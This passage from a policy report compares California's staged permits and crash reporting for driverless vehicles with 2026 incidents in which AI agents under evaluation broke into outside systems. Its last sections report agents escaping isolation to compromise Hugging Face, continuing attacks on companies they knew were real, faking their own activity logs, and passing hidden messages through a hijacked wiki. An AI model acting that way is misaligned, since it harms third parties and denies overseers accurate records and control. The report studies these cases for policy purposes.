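| Public-road miles needed first, light vehicles | None | 50,000 with a safety driver | Another 50,000 without one |
| Public-road miles needed first, heavy vehicles | None | 500,000 with a safety driver | Another 500,000 without one |
| Paid rides under the DMV's rules | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
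| Routine reports, apart from crashes | Monthly: miles, system failures, hard braking | Monthly: miles, immobilisations, hard braking | Quarterly: miles, immobilisations |
| Length of permit | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable | No expiry date |
| Usual notice before suspension | 15 days | 15 days | 30 days |

A company testing driverless cars in California has to report more often than one that has deployed them, and has to renew its permit. The state laws on frontier AI models work the other way round, since their main duty to publish begins at deployment. California's approach to cars makes sense if people know least about a car when it is new. But a deployed fleet can be much larger than a test fleet, and a fault in its shared software could affect every car at once.

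The start-up needs the DMV's approval to add areas, road types, hours or vehicle models, or to raise its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Its safety case has to cover the expected number of cars, but nothing in the rules appears to require a new application to expand from ten taxis to a thousand. The DMV could reduce the fleet's size if problems emerged.

When a company expands its service, the same car can also be in testing and deployment at once. If the start-up's taxis are limited to 35 miles per hour and it wants to use the freeway at 65, it needs an amended deployment permit and 25,000 more test miles. Until the DMV approves the change, the car is deployed on city streets and under test on the freeway. Light vehicles can complete the extra miles with or without a safety driver, so the start-up could launch on the freeway with no driverless experience there, unless the DMV required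 some. An expanding trucking company must complete at least 50,000 driverless miles in California.

A deployment permit lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it, or the company gives it up. The DMV can suspend it immediately if the company has misrepresented safety information, if the cars are under an open federal recall involving their driving system, or if continuing to operate them would pose an imminent hazard.

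### From disengagements to system failures

For years, the best-known measure of a test fleet was its disengagements, the occasions when a car stopped driving itself and a person took over. Companies reported them on the California DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement*, a form that recorded the date, place and cause of each disengagement, and whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it.

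People drew opposite conclusions from these figures. *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, treated disengagements as proof that cars still needed a human driver. Google, which was testing its own cars, told the DMV that "our objective is not to minimize disengages", according to the trade publication Automotive Fleet. Google wanted to collect as much data as it safely could, and set conservative thresholds for handing over control.

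Google had a point, because a company that told its drivers to take over at the first sign of doubt would report more disengagements than a less careful rival. Testing on harder streets would also raise the number. If the public or a regulator judges companies by this number, the companies can improve it by avoiding difficult roads or by leaving the system in control for longer, which may be dangerous.

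The 2026 rules abolished disengagement reports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV accepted the industry's argument that many disengagements are routine or precautionary and have little to do with safety. A company now reports a takeover only if a malfunction in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle stopped the system from driving reliably. It must report such a failure even if a simulation suggests that the car wouldn't have crashed.

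The new measure gives companies less reason to discourage test drivers from being cautious, but more discretion over what counts as a system failure. Suppose a car starts to turn across an oncoming cyclist and the test driver grabs the wheel. If the software misjudged the cyclist's speed, a strict engineer would call this a system failure, but another might say that every component worked as designed, the car would probably have braked in time, and the driver was just being careful. The company would have had to record the event on the old form either way. Under the new rules, the DMV may never learn of it unless the car braked hard enough to trigger a report.

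Hard braking is a useful check because software can find it in the car's logs without anyone deciding who was at fault. But a sharp stop can also be good driving, for instance when a child runs into the road. The DMV limited the reports to faster roads, partly to avoid collecting harmless cases, and dropped a proposal that companies explain the cause of each event.

The rules set no maximum number of failures, immobilisations or crashes for a company that wants to move to the next stage. The mileage threshold measures how much a car has driven, not how well, and is too low to reveal rare dangers. If a system caused a serious crash once every million miles on average, and crashes happened independently, it would have about a 95% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one. A system that caused one every 100,000 miles would still have about a 61% chance.

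The thresholds can therefore rule out a car that fails constantly, but they can't establish that a car is safe. That judgement depends on the safety case and on how closely the DMV examines it.

### Permission to carry passengers

The start-up still can't charge a fare in September 2028. A DMV permit doesn't replace the other licences a business needs, and companies that carry passengers also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing and charter services. According to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the DMV's new rules don't change the Commission's separate requirements for robotaxis.

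The Commission created pilot permits in 2018 and deployment permits in 2020. The main difference is that a company with a pilot permit can carry members of the public in test vehicles but can't charge them, while a company with a deployment permit can charge fares. Each type has one version for cars with a safety driver and another for cars without one. A company needs the corresponding DMV permit before it can get either type.

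The start-up would therefore need a pilot permit to offer free public rides during its tests, and a deployment permit to charge for them. While it waits for the Commission's decision, its taxis count as deployed under the DMV's rules, but it can't charge passengers. The DMV looks at how the car behaves on the road, while the Commission looks at the service a passenger receives.

### States without staged permits

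Other states let companies put driverless cars on the road without a series of permits. A 2017 Texas law let a car operate with no human driver if it was registered and insured, could obey traffic law and carried a recording device. The law set no minimum test mileage. In 2025 Texas added a state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles, but it didn't separate testing from deployment. Arizona relies on a company's written certification that its vehicles meet the legal requirements, along with a plan for dealing with the police.

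In such a state, it matters much less whether a trip is a test. The start-up could have carried paying passengers as soon as it was confident in its cars and had met the state's conditions. The state would have had much less information about the cars before they went into service, and would have relied more on the company's judgement and the threat of lawsuits after a crash.

California's caution has delayed autonomous trucks. The Robot Report's *California lawmakers open the gate for autonomous trucks in the state* (2026) notes that these trucks had made progress in other parts of the country while California still kept them out. That delay came from the state's outright ban on heavy autonomous vehicles, so it doesn't show how much time the staged permits add.

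California now also counts miles driven in those other states when it decides which trucks are ready. A trucking company can drive 400,000 of its first 500,000 miles elsewhere if it gives the DMV the same reports it would have filed for driving in California. The roads must be the same as those it intends to use in California, or comparable in features such as speed, climate and road markings. California can require ten times as many miles from a truck as from a car partly because companies can drive most of them in states that don't require a testing permit.

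## Federal vehicle rules and disputes over what counts as a test

Federal law applies to driverless vehicles in every state, including those that issue no permits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply, and NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles before they go on sale. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions on manufacturing, selling, and importing noncomplying motor vehicles and equipment* bars companies from selling or importing a vehicle that fails these standards, or introducing one into interstate commerce.

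Federal vehicle safety standards mostly cover the vehicle rather than the software that drives it. An ordinary car with self-driving equipment added usually still complies, so a company needs no federal permission to test or sell it. The federal distinction between testing and selling matters mainly for unusual vehicles, such as a shuttle with no mirrors or brake pedal.

### Testing a vehicle without the right to sell it

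In December 2015, Congress exempted vehicles that don't comply with federal vehicle rules if a manufacturer puts them on the road "solely for purposes of testing or evaluation". The manufacturer must agree not to sell the vehicle or offer it for sale when the test ends. The exemption, in Title 49 of the U.S. Code, requires no application and doesn't limit the number of vehicles or the miles they cover. A carmaker can therefore test a non-compliant shuttle on public streets, among pedestrians unaware of the test, though a state may still require a permit.

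The exemption covers only companies that, before it became law, had made and distributed vehicles in the United States that they certified to all the federal standards. A start-up founded in 2018 cannot qualify, but it can ask for one of the U.S. Code's *Special exemptions*, which the Secretary of Transportation may grant for research or demonstrations, on whatever terms the Secretary thinks necessary. In August 2025 NHTSA used this power to let Zoox, an Amazon company, demonstrate robotaxis that have no steering wheel or pedals.

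A company that wants to sell a non-compliant vehicle or deploy it commercially needs a different exemption. It can get one by showing, for example, that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies.

If a carmaker tests 20 shuttles and then obtains an exemption to deploy shuttles of the same design, the exemption doesn't cover the original 20. NHTSA's regulation limits such an exemption to vehicles made on or after the date it takes effect, so the 20 remain test vehicles even though identical shuttles made from that date on can go into service. In a letter of May 2022, NHTSA's *Interpretation ID*, the agency's chief counsel, Ann Carlson, thought it logical to include the test vehicles, because Congress had presumably wanted the promise not to sell them to keep less safe vehicles off the market. But she thought the agency should change the regulation rather than reinterpret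 it.

Congress has considered loosening the rule that vehicles under the testing exemption be used only for testing. Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act on 5 February 2026, and a House panel advanced it five days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). The law firm Sidley's summary, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, says the bill would widen the testing exemption for self-driving vehicles. Under the bill, the government could also let companies carry out "limited commercial operations" during testing, as FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026) reported, so a truck could earn money from freight while it was legally under test.

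In exchange, U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would bar a manufacturer from selling a self-driving system or introducing it into interstate commerce without a safety case, which NHTSA could demand to see. States could no longer prohibit the sale or introduction of a vehicle whose manufacturer had developed a safety case, which could put California's deployment permits in doubt. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

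### Crash reports during tests and after sale

Federal crash reporting depends much less on whether a vehicle is being tested or sold. Since 2021, NHTSA has required named companies to report certain crashes on public roads. The current version of the requirement, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), expressly includes prototypes. It took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

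The order covers self-driving systems (levels 3 to 5) and level 2 systems. A level 2 system can steer and control the car's speed at the same time, but a human driver must stay fully engaged throughout. A crash involving either kind of system is reportable if the system was on at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

| Result of the crash | Self-driving system | Level 2 system |
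|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 or in certain smaller crashes | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

If a robotaxi with a safety driver does $3,000 of damage to a parked car on 9 March, the company has until 15 April to report it. The manufacturer of a customer's level 2 car would not have to report the same crash. The deadline depends on when the company receives notice, and an unverified allegation in a news story or a lawsuit can count as notice. A company that reports late or untruthfully can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related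 series of violations.

Under the order, a prototype counts as a self-driving system if its maker intends the mature version to be one, whether or not a safety operator is present. A company therefore can't take on the lighter duties for level 2 systems by putting an employee behind the wheel of an unfinished self-driving system and calling it level 2. NHTSA notes on its crash-data page that, under earlier versions of the order, companies misclassified some level 2 systems as self-driving and some self-driving systems as level 2.

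The 2025 version of the order gave companies more time to report crashes and reduced what they had to report. NHTSA dropped a one-day deadline for certain crashes, added the $1,000 threshold and stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with no crashes. In May 2026 it decided to keep the order in this form (NHTSA, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026), and it plans to make it a permanent regulation. The reporting duties don't depend on whether a company charges fares.

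NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses, because of the extra work for companies. It didn't require companies to report their fleets' total mileage either, so nobody can tell from the crash reports alone, which NHTSA publishes monthly, whether a company with 40 crashes is more dangerous than one with ten. NHTSA regards the reports as an early warning of defects, which it can then investigate.

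### Uber in San Francisco, 2016

On 14 December 2016, the ride-hailing company Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, with an employee in the driver's seat. It had no testing permit, although about 20 other companies did. California defined an autonomous vehicle as one with technology capable of driving without a person actively controlling or monitoring it. Uber argued that its cars didn't meet this definition because its employees had to monitor them all the time. It compared them with Teslas running Autopilot, which needed no permit.

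The California DMV told Uber the same day to stop until it had a permit. It argued that Uber had equipped the cars with autonomous technology and was testing it, even if a person was monitoring the car. The DMV had the better argument, because its testing rules required a person in the driver's seat. If a supervisor's presence took a car outside the rules, the permit for testing with a safety driver would not have applied to any car.

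Uber kept driving for a week. On 21 December, the DMV revoked the registrations of its 16 cars, saying it should not have issued them without marking the cars as test vehicles. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, had invited the company. In March 2017, Uber obtained the California permit after all.

The permit cost only $150 at the time, so the dispute can't have been about money. Uber presented its refusal as a matter of principle, but the label it chose would also have exempted it from the permit's duties, including reporting crashes and disengagements to the DMV, which made the reports public.

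### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Arizona required no testing permit. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was driving itself at about 40 miles per hour with one employee behind the wheel.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot impose rules or penalties, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous movements, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact,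 it didn't brake immediately because Uber had added a one-second delay to prevent unnecessary hard stops.

Uber relied on the safety driver to handle such emergencies. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about a second before the impact, too late to brake.

The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and lacking an adequate way to counter automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely checked the footage. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's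 simulations for the investigators, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as factors. Arizona had no permit to withdraw, so eight days after the crash Governor Ducey ordered the state's transportation department to suspend Uber's testing, saying the company had failed to meet the state's expectation that public safety come first. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

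Fifteen months earlier, Uber had argued that its cars weren't autonomous because a safety driver like her was present. One crash isn't enough to establish how often safety drivers fail, and one who was watching the road might have saved Herzberg. But staying attentive for hours is hard when the car seldom needs help, and in Tempe neither Uber nor the state was checking that safety drivers did so.

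### Cruise, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had permits to carry paying passengers in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day and played them a video. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the video, and that Cruise's staff knew about the dragging but relied on the video to show it and never mentioned it themselves. The firm blamed bad leadership and found no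 proof of a deliberate plan to mislead.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect, on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public to be around and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, so in effect the DMV sent it back to the first stage.

Cruise's first reports under the federal order had also left out the dragging, but penalties for the inaccurate reports came much later. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and in November it admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. Neither sum was large for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did far more damage, because it stopped the service in the city where Cruise had built its business. Cruise then paused driverless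 operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi work.

A state can halt a dangerous test without a permit system, as Arizona did with Uber, but that took an order from the governor after a death. California's DMV could act on grounds already written into its rules, and it also had milder options. Two months before the Cruise crash, the DMV had asked the company to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise complied.

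### Tesla's customers as drivers

In October 2020, Tesla began sending some of its customers Full Self-Driving Beta, a trial version of software that steers, brakes and turns on city streets. Tesla told California's DMV that the feature was level 2, because the customer had to supervise it. The state's permit rules start at level 3, so neither Tesla nor its customers needed a testing permit.

The DMV accepted this classification, but told a state senator in January 2022 that it was reconsidering, partly because of videos showing dangerous use of the software. It doesn't appear to have reversed its decision. The DMV stated in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (December 2025) that cars with these features cannot now "operate as autonomous vehicles".

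Tesla's argument resembles the one Uber lost, but Tesla has a stronger case under the current rules. Uber's employees were testing a system that Uber meant to run without them, while Tesla sells a product whose instructions require a driver. But Tesla has said for years that the same line of software will eventually drive unsupervised, and a maker's intentions matter under the federal order's definition of a prototype. A regulator could argue that customers are helping to test an unfinished self-driving system. Tesla could answer that supervised driving is a finished product in its own right, and that other carmakers sell level 2 systems.

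Oddly, this classification means that a company with a Californian testing permit needs trained safety drivers and can't charge passengers, while a Tesla owner needs only an ordinary driving licence. In July 2025, Tesla began offering paid rides around San Francisco in cars with a human driver using the software. It could do this because the state didn't regard the cars as autonomous. Tesla holds a permit to test with a safety driver, but it reported no autonomous miles under it for several years after 2019.

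Tesla's cars remain subject to federal law on safety defects, which applies to both level 2 and self-driving systems. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars after NHTSA found that the software could make them break traffic laws at junctions, for example by driving straight on from a turn-only lane. NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025 into reports of cars running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road.

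California took action over Tesla's advertising instead. The DMV licenses car makers and dealers, and state law forbids them to mislead customers. Tesla had advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and had described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla defended itself by citing its right to free speech and arguing that the DMV had implicitly approved the names by doing nothing for years.

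An administrative judge found the terms misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would start. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and avoided suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (17 February 2026).

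Tesla has challenged the finding in the Superior Court of California, according to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. Its complaint, dated 13 February 2026, accused the DMV of "wrongfully and baselessly" calling it a false advertiser and argued that the agency had never proved that consumers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

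Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reported in October that Tesla had changed the name of Full Self-Driving to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading. In the United States, the product is still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

*Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only in cars that join its robotaxi fleet and stay within that fleet's limited areas. In California, a car that drives itself without human supervision is no longer level 2, so Tesla would need the DMV's driverless permits to offer this there.

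## The 2026 evaluations that reached other people's systems, and which laws applied

In 2016 Uber argued that it didn't need a testing permit because its cars weren't autonomous. Testing an AI agent doesn't require a permit, so OpenAI didn't have to make a similar argument when its models broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The models were clearly being tested, but lawyers and journalists disagreed about whether any AI law applied to a test that harmed an outsider.

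More cases became public over the next three months, and they differ in whether anyone meant the model to reach the outside world. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had isolated its models, but the isolation failed. In four incidents at Anthropic, the testers believed they had isolated the model but had left it connected to the internet. In other cases, people had given a model internet access on purpose. Laws on hacking and negligence depend on what someone intended, knew or should have foreseen, so these differences can change a developer's legal position.

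### Isolation that failed

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, in an environment with no direct internet connection. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the public internet anyway on 8 July. They were looking for answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its real users.

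The agents ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. One agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. The agents also used other people's accounts on four other services. OpenAI says the agents relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the remaining two.

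Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated the models' behaviour. According to a summary of their report by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, agents had been leaving messages for one another inside OpenAI's systems. About 1,200 agents found the messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's network prompted an investigation, and on 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI published its account on 21 July, ten days after the compromise began.

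OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 26 May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity that responders traced to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over a shared part of the research environment. The responders took that part offline and added new restrictions. Cyber evaluations restarted on 7 July, and agents were on the internet the next day.

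### Isolation that was never in place

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic had told its models that each hacking exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but some of the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments. Among 141,006 runs, the reviewers found six in which a model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total.

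In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the company as real in its written reasoning but continued the attack.

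In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in the main public library of Python code. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get into its database. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

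Anthropic started its review on 23 July, identified the incidents by the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. It acted quickly once it started looking, but the earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations it had reached by the time it published had not noticed the incidents.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during another exercise from the same partner. The first review had relied on an automated search that missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. It disclosed the January incident on 9 September.

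Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they encountered was simulated. By September it thought this explanation had been too generous to the models. It re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still took offensive actions unless the evidence was unambiguous. A badly configured test gave the models the opportunity, but they also acted recklessly.

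### Access granted on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately connected its test to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that this was AISI's standard practice in cyber testing, which it has since dropped. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI reported this itself on 4 August.

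AISI's rate of nine in 43 isn't comparable to Anthropic's six in 141,006, because AISI ran one kind of challenge with an open connection, while Anthropic's review covered many different exercises.

OpenAI's agent in Australia also had a reason to be online. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the company's research team was using it to study public spending on medicine. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, which is responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. There it retrieved public and non-public files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent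 had read patients' records or other personal information.

OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing old evaluation and training runs, but took another four weeks to tell the Australians. It emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message a day later. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agent reached four Australian government systems, and 84 days passed between the break-in and the email. OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish investigating first and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

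It isn't clear that this was a test. OpenAI came across the episode while reviewing evaluations and training, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards, as agents under evaluation often do. But an agent that looks things up for a research team is doing useful work, which is closer to internal use than to testing.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers evaluations and internal use together. It describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude: running commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. One form was a tip to a local police department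 about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

Anthropic found these cases itself, notified the agencies and described the impact as minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. At least some of the tests therefore had that access by design.

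### A German wiki, and how the cases compare

Another OpenAI case is harder to classify because it is unclear whether the agents had permission to be online. For two months in the spring, they occupied a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, though its leaders had known for weeks. TNW calls it a breakout, which suggests that the agents weren't meant to be online, but OpenAI's research environment gave some tasks controlled web access and others none, so the agents could have started with permission and misused it.

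| Incident | Did the testers intend outside access? | Who suffered the effects | Who noticed first | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No, isolation failed | Hugging Face and holders of accounts on four other services | Hugging Face | 21 July, ten days after the compromise began |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | No, but isolation was never in place | Three organisations, and others that installed the malicious package | Anthropic | 30 July, at least three months after the earliest |
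| Anthropic's fourth incident | No, but isolation was never in place | Outside organisations | Anthropic | 9 September, more than seven months later |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | Yes | People and organisations in nine of 43 runs | AISI | 4 August |
| Medicare portal | Yes | Services Australia and other government bodies | OpenAI | 24 September, 14 weeks later |
| Anthropic's October cases | Yes, in at least some | Website operators, including US government agencies | Anthropic | 9 October |
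| German wiki | Unclear | The wiki's owner | Outside researchers | 5 September, about four months later |

Hugging Face appears to be the only victim that detected a break-in itself. Most of the others depended on a developer searching its own records to find out, and OpenAI and Anthropic searched theirs only after Hugging Face publicly disclosed its break-in. A law whose deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident therefore gives little protection if nobody looks for incidents.

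### Hugging Face under California's reporting law

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 could apply in July. It probably covered OpenAI's models, because GPT-5.6 Sol is a leading commercial model and OpenAI describes the unreleased prototype as similar in scale.

Soon after the disclosure, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined the law's four categories of critical safety incident and ruled out the three that require actual harm. The categories for model weights and loss of control did not apply because the break-in injured nobody, although OpenAI had arguably lost control of its models. The third category requires a catastrophe as the law defines it, and the damage fell far short of that.

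That leaves the fourth category, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. To qualify, the incident also had to meet the category's conditions on evaluations and catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have been deceptive, since they had got past their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. Another reading was that the agents had simply used every means available. At that point, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

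According to Mission Local, the METR and Redwood report of late August found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This is much better evidence of deception than breaking out of a test environment, because a false log misleads anyone who relies on it to see what an agent did. It seems weak to argue that an agent might falsify a log to make its answer look honestly earned, without aiming to disable anyone's monitoring, because developers monitor their agents partly through those logs.

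Arnold and Llerena considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet. Better hacking skills make the possible consequences of an agent's actions more serious, but so do most improvements in AI. This incident caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far less harm than the disasters described in the statute.

OpenAI's technical report supports the other side. It calls the break-in the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, and describes their abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape". The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control and an unsupervised cyberattack. OpenAI lost control of a model, which led to a small version of such an attack on Hugging Face. A court could reasonably decide that an incident can demonstrate an increased risk of a large attack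 even if it was not itself a large attack. Otherwise, the condition would add little to the category for catastrophes that have already happened.

The state took the narrower view. On 10 August, at a hearing of the California Assembly's privacy committee, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. That is true, but it leaves unclear which condition this incident failed to meet. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs, and the office doesn't appear to have reconsidered since.

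Given the later evidence, whether the incident meets the test seems a close question that depends on catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object to the test more generally, because officials often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether risk has increased, until they have the facts a report would give them.

The missing report made little practical difference in this case. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its models to the break-in, so a report would have been due by 4 August. It would have needed little more than the date and a short summary, and OpenAI had already published more than that.

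### Did the evaluation clause exclude the break-in?

Some accounts give a simpler reason why OpenAI had nothing to report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that SB 53 "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation. If that were right, no incident during a test would be reportable, and the arguments about deception and risk would be irrelevant.

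Arnold and Llerena read the clause differently, and the wording supports their reading, because it excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. ExploitGym was designed to test whether models could exploit security flaws in a controlled environment. OpenAI wasn't testing whether the models would deceive it or attack another company.

The clause concerns the developer's own controls, which OpenAI wanted to hold, and not the controls in the exercise, which the models were meant to defeat. This counts against KQED's reading, though that reading has some support. OpenAI's instructions encouraged complicated attacks, and it had removed the filters that normally block them. Hacking involves getting past controls, so one might say that the test elicited exactly what happened.

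### The other incidents under SB 53

Anthropic's four incidents are easier to exclude. They caused no reported injuries, and Anthropic says Claude never tried to hide evidence of what it had done. The machines were also already online, so there was no barrier for the models to get past by deception.

When Anthropic later tested new monitoring software on the record of the Mythos 5 run, the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the software to conclude that no real harm was taking place. Anthropic also found weak evidence that some of these statements didn't match the model's internal state. A model that reliably misled a live monitor this way might meet the condition on deception, but the actual run had no such monitor.

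The reporting duty is also limited when an outside body runs the evaluation, as in AISI's test, because the controls usually belong to that body rather than the developer. If a model tricked AISI's staff and escaped AISI's monitoring, it arguably would not have deceived Anthropic, so Anthropic would not have to report the incident unless someone was hurt.

The Medicare break-in probably fails for similar reasons. The agent misused a server in Australia, but there is no sign that it misled OpenAI. The wiki is a better candidate, because agents that post messages on an abandoned website may be avoiding their developer's monitoring. Even so, the 18,000 posts there are poor evidence of an approaching catastrophe.

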